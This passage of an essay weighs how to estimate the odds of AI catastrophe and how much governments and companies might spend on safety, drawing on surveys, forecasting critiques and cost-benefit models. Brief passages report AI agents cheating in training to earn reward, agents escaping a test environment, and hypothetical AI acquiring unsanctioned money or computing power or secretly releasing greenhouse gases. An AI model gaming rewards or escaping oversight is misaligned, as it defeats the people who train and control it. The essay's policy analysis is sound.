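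So a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting or AI research. The scoring rules also encourage exaggeration, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts the chance of an event at zero if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err on the high side.

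All this shows that forecasters could exaggerate the risk without anyone noticing, but not that they have. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. That rule is fair for a licence or a ban but suits a research grant less well. A government deciding whether to fund research needs to know why estimates might be too low as well as too high.

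### What a budget already assumes

Unlike a commentator, a treasury can't decline to answer, because whatever it spends, even nothing, implies something about the odds. Suppose that a disaster would cost $100 trillion and that a $1 billion testing programme would halve the chance of it. (Pricing such a disaster is a problem for cost-benefit models.) If the chance without the programme is *p*, the programme saves *p* × ½ × $100 trillion on average, which is more than it costs whenever *p* is above one in 50,000. A government that accepts these figures but doesn't fund the programme is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

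A funder might reject a programme meant to halve the risk because it doubts the programme would do so. Its budget therefore reflects both how likely it thinks catastrophe is and how well it thinks the remedy would work. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely can consistently spend nothing if he thinks nothing would reduce the risk.

This also makes p(doom) hard to use in setting a budget, because what matters is how much the spending would change the chance of catastrophe. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that the odds of an asteroid impact leave out efforts to deflect it, so we know the risk if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, since companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Estimates therefore rest on different assumptions. Christiano's 50 percent assumes that people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, while New Humanist reports that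 an earlier estimate by Hinton, of 10 percent within 30 years, assumed no strong regulation.

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the same essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. If nobody can know the odds, they can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary or that it would probably make matters worse. He was happy to support policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but he wanted them to help if the risk is high, too. That seems right, but it is a harder test to pass. Better hospital software is useful even if the risk is negligible, but it may do very little if the risk is high.

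### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), included 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. In one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of something as bad as extinction.

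AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median on the extinction question had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. AI Impacts warns that the accuracy of expert opinion on such a question is uncertain. It also thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

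The low response rate matters if worried people were more likely to reply, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints about these surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round, while Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. If the people who didn't reply were only half as likely to give 10 percent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 percent rather than 51, a big drop that would still leave many worried researchers.

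The wording of a question may affect survey answers more than who replies. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. The two questions sound nearly the same, and the survey's designers aren't sure why the answers are 56 years apart. If wording can change researchers' forecasts about their own field that much, it is hard to put much weight on the difference between a 5 and a 10 percent chance of extinction.

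Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of around 50 percent on a similar question among people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Numbers can spread by repetition, too. When researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the answers came to about 10 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) says this figure probably reflects published polls, among other training data.

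*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gives this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10 percent chance if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The 10 percent figure is about two thirds of the expert's total for catastrophes of that size from any cause.

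| Survey | Disaster caused by AI | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | AI specialists | 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI researchers | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI researchers | 10% |
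| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Experts | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Experts | 10% |

Panels also disagree about smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. They surely aren't independent, but the contrast with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is still large. Its experts gave an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage at most a 25 percent chance of happening by 2031, though they thought it more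 likely than not by 2050.

Researchers who admit the risk also disagree about what to do about it. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72 percent wanted more safety research, but when asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster and 34 percent slower. Portfolio also mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can, somewhat oddly, think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry mostly about other things.

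### The record of forecasts

People who predict disaster have often been wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and no famine came close to that. Such failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster. They are weaker evidence about predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one, so the record could only contain failures. People also sometimes avert a disaster by heeding the warning.

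Predictions about AI have gone wrong in both directions. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061 when asked in 2016, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023, and later by 2042. Pinker, as noted earlier, also underestimated language models. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do, and the next few years will test both forecasts.

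Even if the laboratory heads won that argument, they would have shown only that they understand how fast AI improves. The chance of extinction is roughly the chance that someone builds a very capable system, times the chance that people then lose control of it, times the chance that losing control kills everyone. Two forecasters could both give the first step 80 percent. One gives each of the other steps 50 percent and arrives at 20 percent. The other gives them 1 percent and 10 percent and arrives at 0.08 percent. Their records on AI progress would be identical, though one thinks extinction is 250 times as likely as the other does.

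Narayanan and Kapoor do think that governments can use forecasts of AI's abilities if the question is meaningful. When they wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined matching human intelligence by performance on graduate exams, which they consider almost irrelevant to policy.

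The institute's panel shows that AI progress bears on the risk. If the sceptics have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, the panel's rapid scenario deserves more weight than they gave it. But we still wouldn't know whether 10 percent is the right figure within that scenario. The panel's members disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity, and we can't settle that with benchmarks.

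### Pascal's mugging

In Nick Bostrom's dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Anyone who decides by multiplying probabilities by stakes, with no limit on the stakes, can be exploited in the same way.

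Some arguments hold that preventing extinction should always come first. Narayanan and Kapoor compare these to Pascal's wager, in which even the smallest chance that God exists outweighs everything else because heaven lasts forever. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss because it prevents all future human lives, then any probability above zero is enough to make preventing it the top priority.

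The comparison with Pascal's mugging works well when the chance of extinction is one in a billion, because the argument for a large budget then relies, as the mugger's does, on a huge and speculative number. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction comes to eight expected deaths, which would justify only a very small budget. Justifying a large budget requires counting future people. If there might be ten million billion of them, the expected loss rises to ten million lives, but that figure depends on a guess about the distant future, and another guess could make it a thousand times larger or smaller.

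A one in 100 chance that everyone dies means an expected loss of 80 million people alive today, without counting future generations. People buy fire insurance against smaller chances than that, and no airline could keep flying if one flight in 100 crashed. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent means about 30 million expected deaths. If many grants together would lower the risk meaningfully, the case for funding them isn't a Pascal's mugging (an argument that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff), even if each grant lowers the risk by only one part in a billion.

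Narayanan and Kapoor have a different objection to a figure of 1 percent, which is that no method supports it. This worries them because they accept that a 1 percent chance of billions of deaths would justify far more spending, and perhaps drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Only better evidence, or a way of choosing that depends less on the figure, can answer their objection.

### Choosing when nobody knows the odds

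Suppose the government with the testing programme could also halt advanced AI altogether, which would remove the risk but cost $2 trillion in lost benefits. Suppose also that its advisers put the chance of the $100 trillion disaster somewhere between one in a million and one in 100. In this table, the cost of each choice includes the expected cost of the disaster, except in the last column, which gives the most the government could lose. All the figures are invented.

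| Choice | Cost if the chance is one in a million | Cost if the chance is one in 100 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0.1 billion | $1,000 billion | $100,000 billion |
| Testing programme | $1.05 billion | $501 billion | $100,001 billion |
| Halt | $2,000 billion | $2,000 billion | $2,000 billion |

Under the expected value rule, the government chooses whatever costs least on average. It would do nothing if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million and test if it were one in 100. If it gives the two possibilities equal weight, the chance comes to about half a percent, and testing costs much less on average than doing nothing. The rule is clear and easy to check, but it requires a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the equal weights are just another guess.

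A government that prepares for the worst case needs no probabilities. It looks only at the last column and chooses the halt. Strangely, this rule ranks doing nothing above testing, because testing might fail, and the government would then lose $1 billion on top of the disaster's $100 trillion. The rule ignores any reduction in the chance of disaster, and a government following it would pay for a halt that cost $99 trillion. The precautionary principle, read strictly, comes close to this rule, though the version that Druzin and colleagues defend leaves open which measures to choose.

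A halt also has a worst case, which the table omits. An essay in New Humanist warns that democracies frightened by AI might adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. It argues that AI laws should be limited in scope and reversible, and notes that even the European Union's AI Act, which it mostly praises, has no firm expiry date. Once a government includes tyranny, or a rival state that ignores the halt, among the possible outcomes, it can no longer decide what to do by looking at the worst case.

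The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed that governments buy a margin of safety against catastrophic harms. They would pay somewhat more than the expected loss justifies, as people do for insurance, while still counting what the protection costs and any new dangers it creates. If the government's best guess at the odds of catastrophe is one in 100,000, the testing programme saves $500 million on average and costs $1 billion. The programme is not worth its cost on expected value alone, but a government that wants a margin of safety might reasonably pay the extra $500 million. It would still refuse the halt, which costs twice as much as it saves even if the odds are one in 100.

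Sunstein's approach seems the most sensible of the three for a danger like this, though it leaves open how large the margin should be. Choosing a margin still requires a rough idea of the odds. If the chance of disaster is one in 100,000, the testing programme costs twice its expected benefit, which is a prudent margin. If the chance is one in a billion, it costs 20,000 times its expected benefit, which is unreasonable. But a rough idea may be enough for the testing programme, which pays for itself if the chance is above one in 50,000. The superforecasters' median is 190 times that, so the programme would still be worth buying if their estimate were too high by a factor of 100. The halt beats the testing programme only if the chance of disaster is above about 4 percent, and the survey medians lie on both sides of that. So, as long as the programme works roughly as well as the government thinks,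 the odds are known well enough to justify cheap precautions, but not to justify or rule out very expensive ones.

### Looking at the pathways

A government can also set the odds aside and ask how a disaster would happen. RAND did this for human extinction in a 2025 study, trying to rule out one scenario after another. It ruled out nuclear war, as described earlier, but not a secret release of powerful greenhouse gases. A scenario that can't be ruled out may still be extremely unlikely, but describing it in detail can show a government which safeguards would help. An AI trying to overheat the planet would have to make enormous quantities of gas without anybody noticing, so better monitoring of the atmosphere would obstruct it, and officials can estimate what that monitoring would cost.

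The Breakthrough Journal essay objects that such an AI could also build more warheads. This is a real problem for RAND's conclusions, because the result for each scenario depends on which resources the analysts assume the AI can get, and they should assume the same resources in every scenario. It is less of a problem for RAND's method, which the essay recommends.

The essay's account of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the method with a real case. OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat in training because undetected cheating earned a reward. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, put them in a badly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. It could have changed any of this without having an opinion about p(doom). When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked how AI might cause a major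 accident, it most often named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, so those are sensible places to look next.

The method's weakness is that it covers only the pathways somebody has thought of. Hinton says there are "countless other ways" for AI to get rid of people if it wanted to, and a capable planner would look for one that nobody had blocked. The method is therefore more useful for systems like today's than for a superintelligence. A partial remedy is to spend first on obstructing the steps that many pathways share. In nearly every story about losing control, the AI system has to get money or computers that its operators didn't mean it to have, so making that difficult would also hinder some of the pathways nobody has thought of.

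## What cost-benefit calculations say about how much to spend and when

### Current spending

The best-known estimate of spending on catastrophic risks from AI is about $50 million, but it is for 2020. Growiec and Prettner (2026) still cited it in April 2026 in *The Economics of p(doom)*, along with a 2022 count of about 400 people working on AI alignment worldwide. They add that the number of people working on alignment has surely grown since, but so has the number making AI more capable.

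Computing power allows a more recent comparison, at least for one company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research computing for safety in one week of 2026. Safety's share of all the company's computing was smaller, because Anthropic also uses computing to serve customers. Its spending on computing doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, so a fixed safety budget would have fallen to about a quarter of its original share over that year. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it has since disbanded the team responsible for that work. In 2024, Bengio and other researchers asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

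These shares are some evidence of companies' priorities, but not of whether they spend enough. To judge that, economists compare the cost of a safety programme with the value of the reduction in risk.

### Pricing a small risk

American agencies compare the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it prevents by using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The agencies use roughly that figure, though it doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for $10 million.

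At $10 million a life, eliminating a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. A programme that removes a tenth of that risk, cutting it to 0.9 percent, is worth $10,000 a person. If the initial risk is only 0.01 percent, removing a tenth of it is worth $100 a person, or $34 billion for 340 million Americans. The table shows the most the whole country should pay, as a one-time expense, for programmes of different quality.

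| Risk of death without the programme | Removes a tenth of the risk | Removes a hundredth | Removes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.4 trillion | $340 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% | $340 billion | $34 billion | $0 |
| 0.01% | $34 billion | $3.4 billion | $0 |

A programme that does nothing to reduce the risk is worth nothing, however large the risk is. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.01 percent but knows of a programme that would remove a tenth of it should pay ten times as much as someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent but knows only of a programme that would remove a ten-thousandth of it. Much of the public argument is about the size of the risk, and the surveys showed that estimates of it are unreliable. But people know even less about how much of the risk a given sum would remove.

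The method works best for small risks, because people can't pay more than they have. $100,000 is more than American GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year. The method may also undervalue protection against extinction. Growiec and Prettner point out that humanity may be less willing to risk everybody dying at once than individuals are to risk their own separate deaths. An American agency that counts only American lives ignores about 96 percent of the people an effective programme would protect. If every government did the same and waited for another to pay, they would all spend too little.

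### Jones's comparison with Covid

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to AI by comparing it with the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity to limit it. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

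The comparison shows that a rich country can give up that much when people are frightened. It is weaker evidence that the country should, and Jones himself says there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. People also stayed at home to avoid a disease that was already killing people around them, and they knew that staying at home worked. Nobody has comparable evidence that a programme to prevent an AI takeover would work.

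Jones therefore builds a model. A representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. After a period, ten years in the main case, the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The person should keep spending until another dollar would buy less safety than it costs in lost consumption, and at that point

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety and *δ* is the remaining risk. *V* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first uses numbers he considers low. He values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times annual consumption of $56,000, so *V* is about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and an *η* of 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent. He concludes that spending at least 1.8 percent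 of GDP could be justified.

The full model replaces the guess about *η* with a curve. In the main case, no amount of money can remove more than half of the 1 percent risk. Spending equal to a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. Returns therefore diminish steadily. The model's best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

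| Assumption changed | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

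He also ran the model ten million times with assumptions drawn at random, including risks anywhere between zero and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs, but zero in a third. Spending nothing is also best in the main case if the risk is changed to about 0.1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

These shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of consumption for ten years costs about $88,000 a person, at $56,000 a year. That lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations in the March 2025 version seem to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten. If people are charged for all ten years, the first dollar buys about 60 cents' worth of safety, and the best choice in the main case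 is to spend nothing.

But a modest budget could still be a bargain, because that result depends on a pessimistic guess about what spending can achieve. Nobody has measured how much risk a year's American GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove, or even how much the first billion would. If the country spent $29 billion, or $85 a person, the programme would pay for itself by removing about one part in 600 of the removable risk. On Jones's curve, it would remove only about one part in 1,400. A few reliable ways of containing AI agents might do much better than that, and research that led nowhere would do worse. So the calculation gives little support to spending a tenth of GDP, but a much smaller programme could be worthwhile even if it removed only a small share of the risk.

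### A planner who pays forever

Growiec and Prettner ask how much a benevolent planner, choosing for everyone, would give up to eliminate the risk. They conclude that the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even if the odds were as low as Yann LeCun estimates. For Americans, that would be about $1.9 trillion a year.

The calculation starts when AI has already taken over. There is then a 1 percent chance that everybody dies immediately and, if they don't, a 1 percent chance that everybody dies 50 years later. People can eliminate both risks by making a payment that continues forever, which guarantees them a world where the economy grows by 5 to 40 percent a year. The acceptable payment ranges from about 12 to 98 percent of consumption, depending on that growth rate and the planner's discount rate.

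About 2 percent is far above LeCun's own figure, which Growiec and Prettner give as less than 0.01 percent. The numbers they invent to match his figure include only a one-in-200 chance that AI takes over. A planner who had to start paying today, before knowing whether that would happen, would pay roughly 0.06 percent of consumption instead of 12 percent, or about $12 billion a year in the United States. That is still a lot for someone who agrees with LeCun, but it assumes the spending removes the risk completely. The planner would pay only about $120 million a year for a programme that removed a hundredth of the risk.

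The results also depend heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. Suppose AI would make the economy grow by 30 percent a year and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, the planner would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction to get that growth. If further wealth soon adds very little, as in a setting Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance. If the value of extra wealth falls one step faster still, the maximum is about one in 87,000. Growiec and Prettner say that economists have hardly studied how people's ordinary caution about money carries over to extinction, and that the results should be treated carefully.

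Growiec and Prettner conclude that society's underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But what a planner would pay to remove a danger is only an upper limit on a sensible budget. A patient might pay $100,000 for a cure, but a medicine that doesn't work isn't worth that much. Growiec and Prettner give strong reasons to want the danger removed, but much less evidence that anyone can remove it.

### Leaving out distant generations

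Most of these calculations deliberately leave out people who have not been born, because arguments that count them tend to justify too much. Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) agree with longtermists that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes, but think that a prominent longtermist argument goes too far because it would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

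Counting possible future people leads to the problem that Pascal's mugging illustrated. At $10 million a life, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is worth $80,000 if only people alive now count, but $100 billion if ten million billion possible future people count too. A government that counted them would have to tax its citizens heavily for tiny reductions in risk, and Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't base its policy on that.

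They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which agencies already use for safety rules, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes than they do now. They would have governments fund whatever passes that test, and add what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for later generations. This seems right as a rule for governments. It lets people support the same programme whether or not they care about the distant future. It also sets a limit that the longtermist argument lacks, since a government would turn down a programme that cost more than its benefits to living people plus whatever those people chose to give.

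The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the longtermist calculations are right. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that believing in a high risk usually lowers the value of reducing it, because if the risk stays high century after century, people who survive this century will probably not last much longer.

Suppose each century carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. People who get through this one can expect about ten centuries in all, so lowering this century's risk by one percentage point gains 1 percent of ten centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is only 1 percent a century, people can expect about a hundred centuries, and the same one-point reduction gains a whole century, ten times as much. A tenth of a century for eight billion people is still 80 billion years of life, which is plenty of reason to reduce the risk. But when the risk is this high in every century,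 the calculation no longer includes the trillions of future lives that can make any other use of money look trivial.

Longtermists can reply that the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, so humanity would have a very long future if it survived this century. Thorstad considers this claim poorly supported. AI could reduce the danger in this way, for instance by designing vaccines against every new disease, but Growiec and Prettner note that it could equally make other dangers worse, for instance by designing new diseases.

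Another reply, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, is that the risk may be much lower than people assume, and that the low estimates matter most when nobody knows which estimate is right. Humanity can expect to last 1,000 years if the yearly extinction risk is 0.1 percent, and 10,000 years if it is 0.01 percent. If both estimates are equally credible, the average is 5,500 years, far longer than the higher risk alone would imply. This restores some of the expected value of the future, but only by giving weight to the possibility that the risk is low.

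In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad corrects what he sees as three mistakes in the usual calculations. His corrected value for reducing existential risk is far below the leading estimates, possibly low enough to threaten the case for prioritizing it. His objections matter a lot to a donor who is considering AI safety over malaria nets for the sake of future generations. They hardly affect Shulman and Thornley's argument or the $34 billion in the earlier example, because both are based on benefits to people who are already alive.

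### The case for waiting

A danger can justify spending eventually without justifying much this year. *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, a blog essay, recommends starting with no more than a few million dollars for academics to investigate from scratch what kind of technology might lead to AGI, whether anyone can predict when it will come, and whether it would be dangerous. They would publish in peer-reviewed journals and be free to conclude that there was nothing to fear. If evidence of danger accumulated, funders would spend more.

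The essayist compares AI risk with other rare disasters. NASA's next big asteroid-defence project is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope due to launch in 2027 that will look for threatening asteroids. Volcanologists want a satellite to watch for dangerous eruptions, and health officials monitor disease outbreaks. In each case scientists are gathering information, whereas the essayist thinks most AI safety money goes to people who have already made up their minds.

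Investigating before spending is good advice, because it can save a lot of money. If there is an even chance that a planned $1 billion programme is unnecessary, a $10 million study that settled the matter would save $500 million on average. But the asteroid example doesn't support a budget of only a few million dollars, since a space telescope costs far more. AI might also come faster while academics study it, whereas asteroids don't speed up while astronomers count them. The line between investigating the danger and assuming it is also less clear than the essay suggests. Testing whether a model hides its mistakes from its developers, for example, is ordinary safety research and also one of the best ways to find out whether the danger is real.

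The essayist's best argument for waiting is an analogy with nuclear weapons. If people in the 1890s had correctly feared that somebody would one day build bombs able to destroy cities, and that one might go off by accident, they could have done almost nothing about it, because they didn't know how such a bomb would work. By the 1940s people knew, and the essayist guesses that their efforts to prevent accidents could then do millions of times as much good. If nobody knows how AGI will work, money spent on making it safe might be wasted in the same way, and a patient funder would wait.

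Waiting is harmful, though, if the knowledge comes too late to use. In an example with invented numbers, a government has $2 billion to spend. Early on, the first billion removes 2 percent of the risk and the second removes 1 percent. Later, the first removes 8 percent and the second 2.5 percent, but only if the danger hasn't already arrived. The second billion achieves less in both periods because researchers take up the most promising ideas first. The table shows how much of the risk each plan removes on average.

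| Plan | 10% chance that late work comes too late | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend both billions early | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Spend one early and one late | 9.2% | 6% | 2.8% |
| Spend both late | 9.45% | 5.25% | 1.05% |

Waiting is best if the chance that late work comes too late is below about 20 percent, and spending everything early is best only if that chance is above about 88 percent. In between, the government should split the money, even though the first billion spent late does four times as much good as the first billion spent early if it comes in time. This is because returns diminish, so a government that saves all its money for later gives up its best early project to fund its second-best late one.

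If late work were a million times as effective, the government should wait unless the danger was almost certain to arrive before that work could be done. Late work may have had such an advantage in the 1890s, but this is harder to believe of AI in 2026, when researchers can experiment on agents that have already escaped from a test. Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, which supports the essayist's view, but he no longer thinks this of today's models. Early work on containing and understanding models should carry over if AGI grows out of today's methods, but if AGI comes from something quite different, much of that work will be useless and the essayist will have been right to wait.

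The plan to wait also requires funders to increase spending quickly when evidence appears. A legislature can multiply a budget by a hundred in a year, but nobody can train a hundred times as many researchers that fast. Paying for some researchers before they are strictly needed makes the later money more useful.

### How quickly returns fall, and who gives up what

Gan looks at a narrower budget, the computing power of one AI company. In his model, the company starts by giving 5 percent to safety research, 50 percent to research that makes models more capable, and 45 percent to customers. He assumes that AI has just become able to automate coding and that, at full speed, it will surpass the best human experts in 18 months. He puts the chance that people lose control during that time at 75 percent. He takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats it as a supposition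 rather than an estimate.

More safety research lowers that chance, but each addition lowers it less. Half of what the company learns about safety requires no dedicated computing and comes, for instance, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing devoted to it. Doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The next table shows what happens when customers give up some of the services they would have had during the 18 months and the company uses the freed computing power for safety, keeping the shares constant.

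| Services customers give up | Chance of catastrophe | Points removed for each further 1% given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | |
| 11.5% | 57.7% | 1.5 |
| 34.5% | 40.9% | 0.7 |
| 69.1% | 31.2% | 0.3 |

The first sacrifices do about five times as much good as the last. The square root is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true curve, but diminishing returns are plausible. They are a reason for a company that spends very little on safety to spend more, even if it would be wasteful to use half its computing power for it.

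Safety research also does more good when it is done early. In Gan's best plan at the first level of sacrifice, the company starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and is back down to 5 percent halfway through the climb in capability. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for a constant share at the same loss to customers. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the same kind of plan cuts it to 14 percent. What researchers learn early protects people through all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less at the start, when there is less computing power to give up and the models are weaker.

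Gan's result differs from the case for waiting because the two assume different rates of improvement in safety research. Gan's main case assumes that researchers learn as much from a month of safety work at the beginning of the 18 months as at the end. The conclusion would reverse only if safety research became more than three times as productive over that period. The essayist expects improvements of up to a millionfold, though over decades. Gan's result is therefore much better guidance for a company once powerful AI is close than for a government deciding what to do years beforehand.

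Gan also compares taking extra computing for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. If it comes from customers, new abilities arrive on schedule, but people get less use of AI in the meantime. Taking it from research preserves customers' service but delays better models, which also gives safety researchers more time. Customers are the better source if the company could give them its research computers as soon as it finished developing the model, because any delay would then postpone a large improvement in service. Otherwise the company should slow its capability research too. According to Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing was for purposes other than serving paying customers. When research takes so large a share, cutting it a little causes little delay, and Gan finds that capability research is then the better source in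 either case.

All these calculations assume that safety research does no harm, but what researchers learn about controlling a model can also help them build a stronger one. Suppose a $1 billion programme removes 2 percent of the risk, but its discoveries speed up AI development enough to add 3 percent. The programme would increase the risk overall, so it wouldn't be worth running even if it were free. Gan finds that a company loses little by committing itself to a fixed share for safety before it knows how well the research will work, unless the research also makes AI more capable. So before paying for a safety project, a funder should ask what else its results could be used for.

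## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention and money from present harms

The cost-benefit calculations count the cost of AI safety to taxpayers, consumers or a company's customers. Some critics think that warnings of extinction also harm people whom AI has already hurt, such as someone a biased program has turned down for a job, by drawing away the researchers, legislators and donors they need to take an interest in the problem. If these critics are right, even a warning that costs nothing to make does harm, and people who believe in the risk of extinction should count that harm too.

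### The complaint

In 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial against what its editors called doomsday talk. The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reprints a passage in which the editors argue that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editors also argue that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, who directs the institute, said that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, describes such critics as wanting to push the subject aside or into the distant future.

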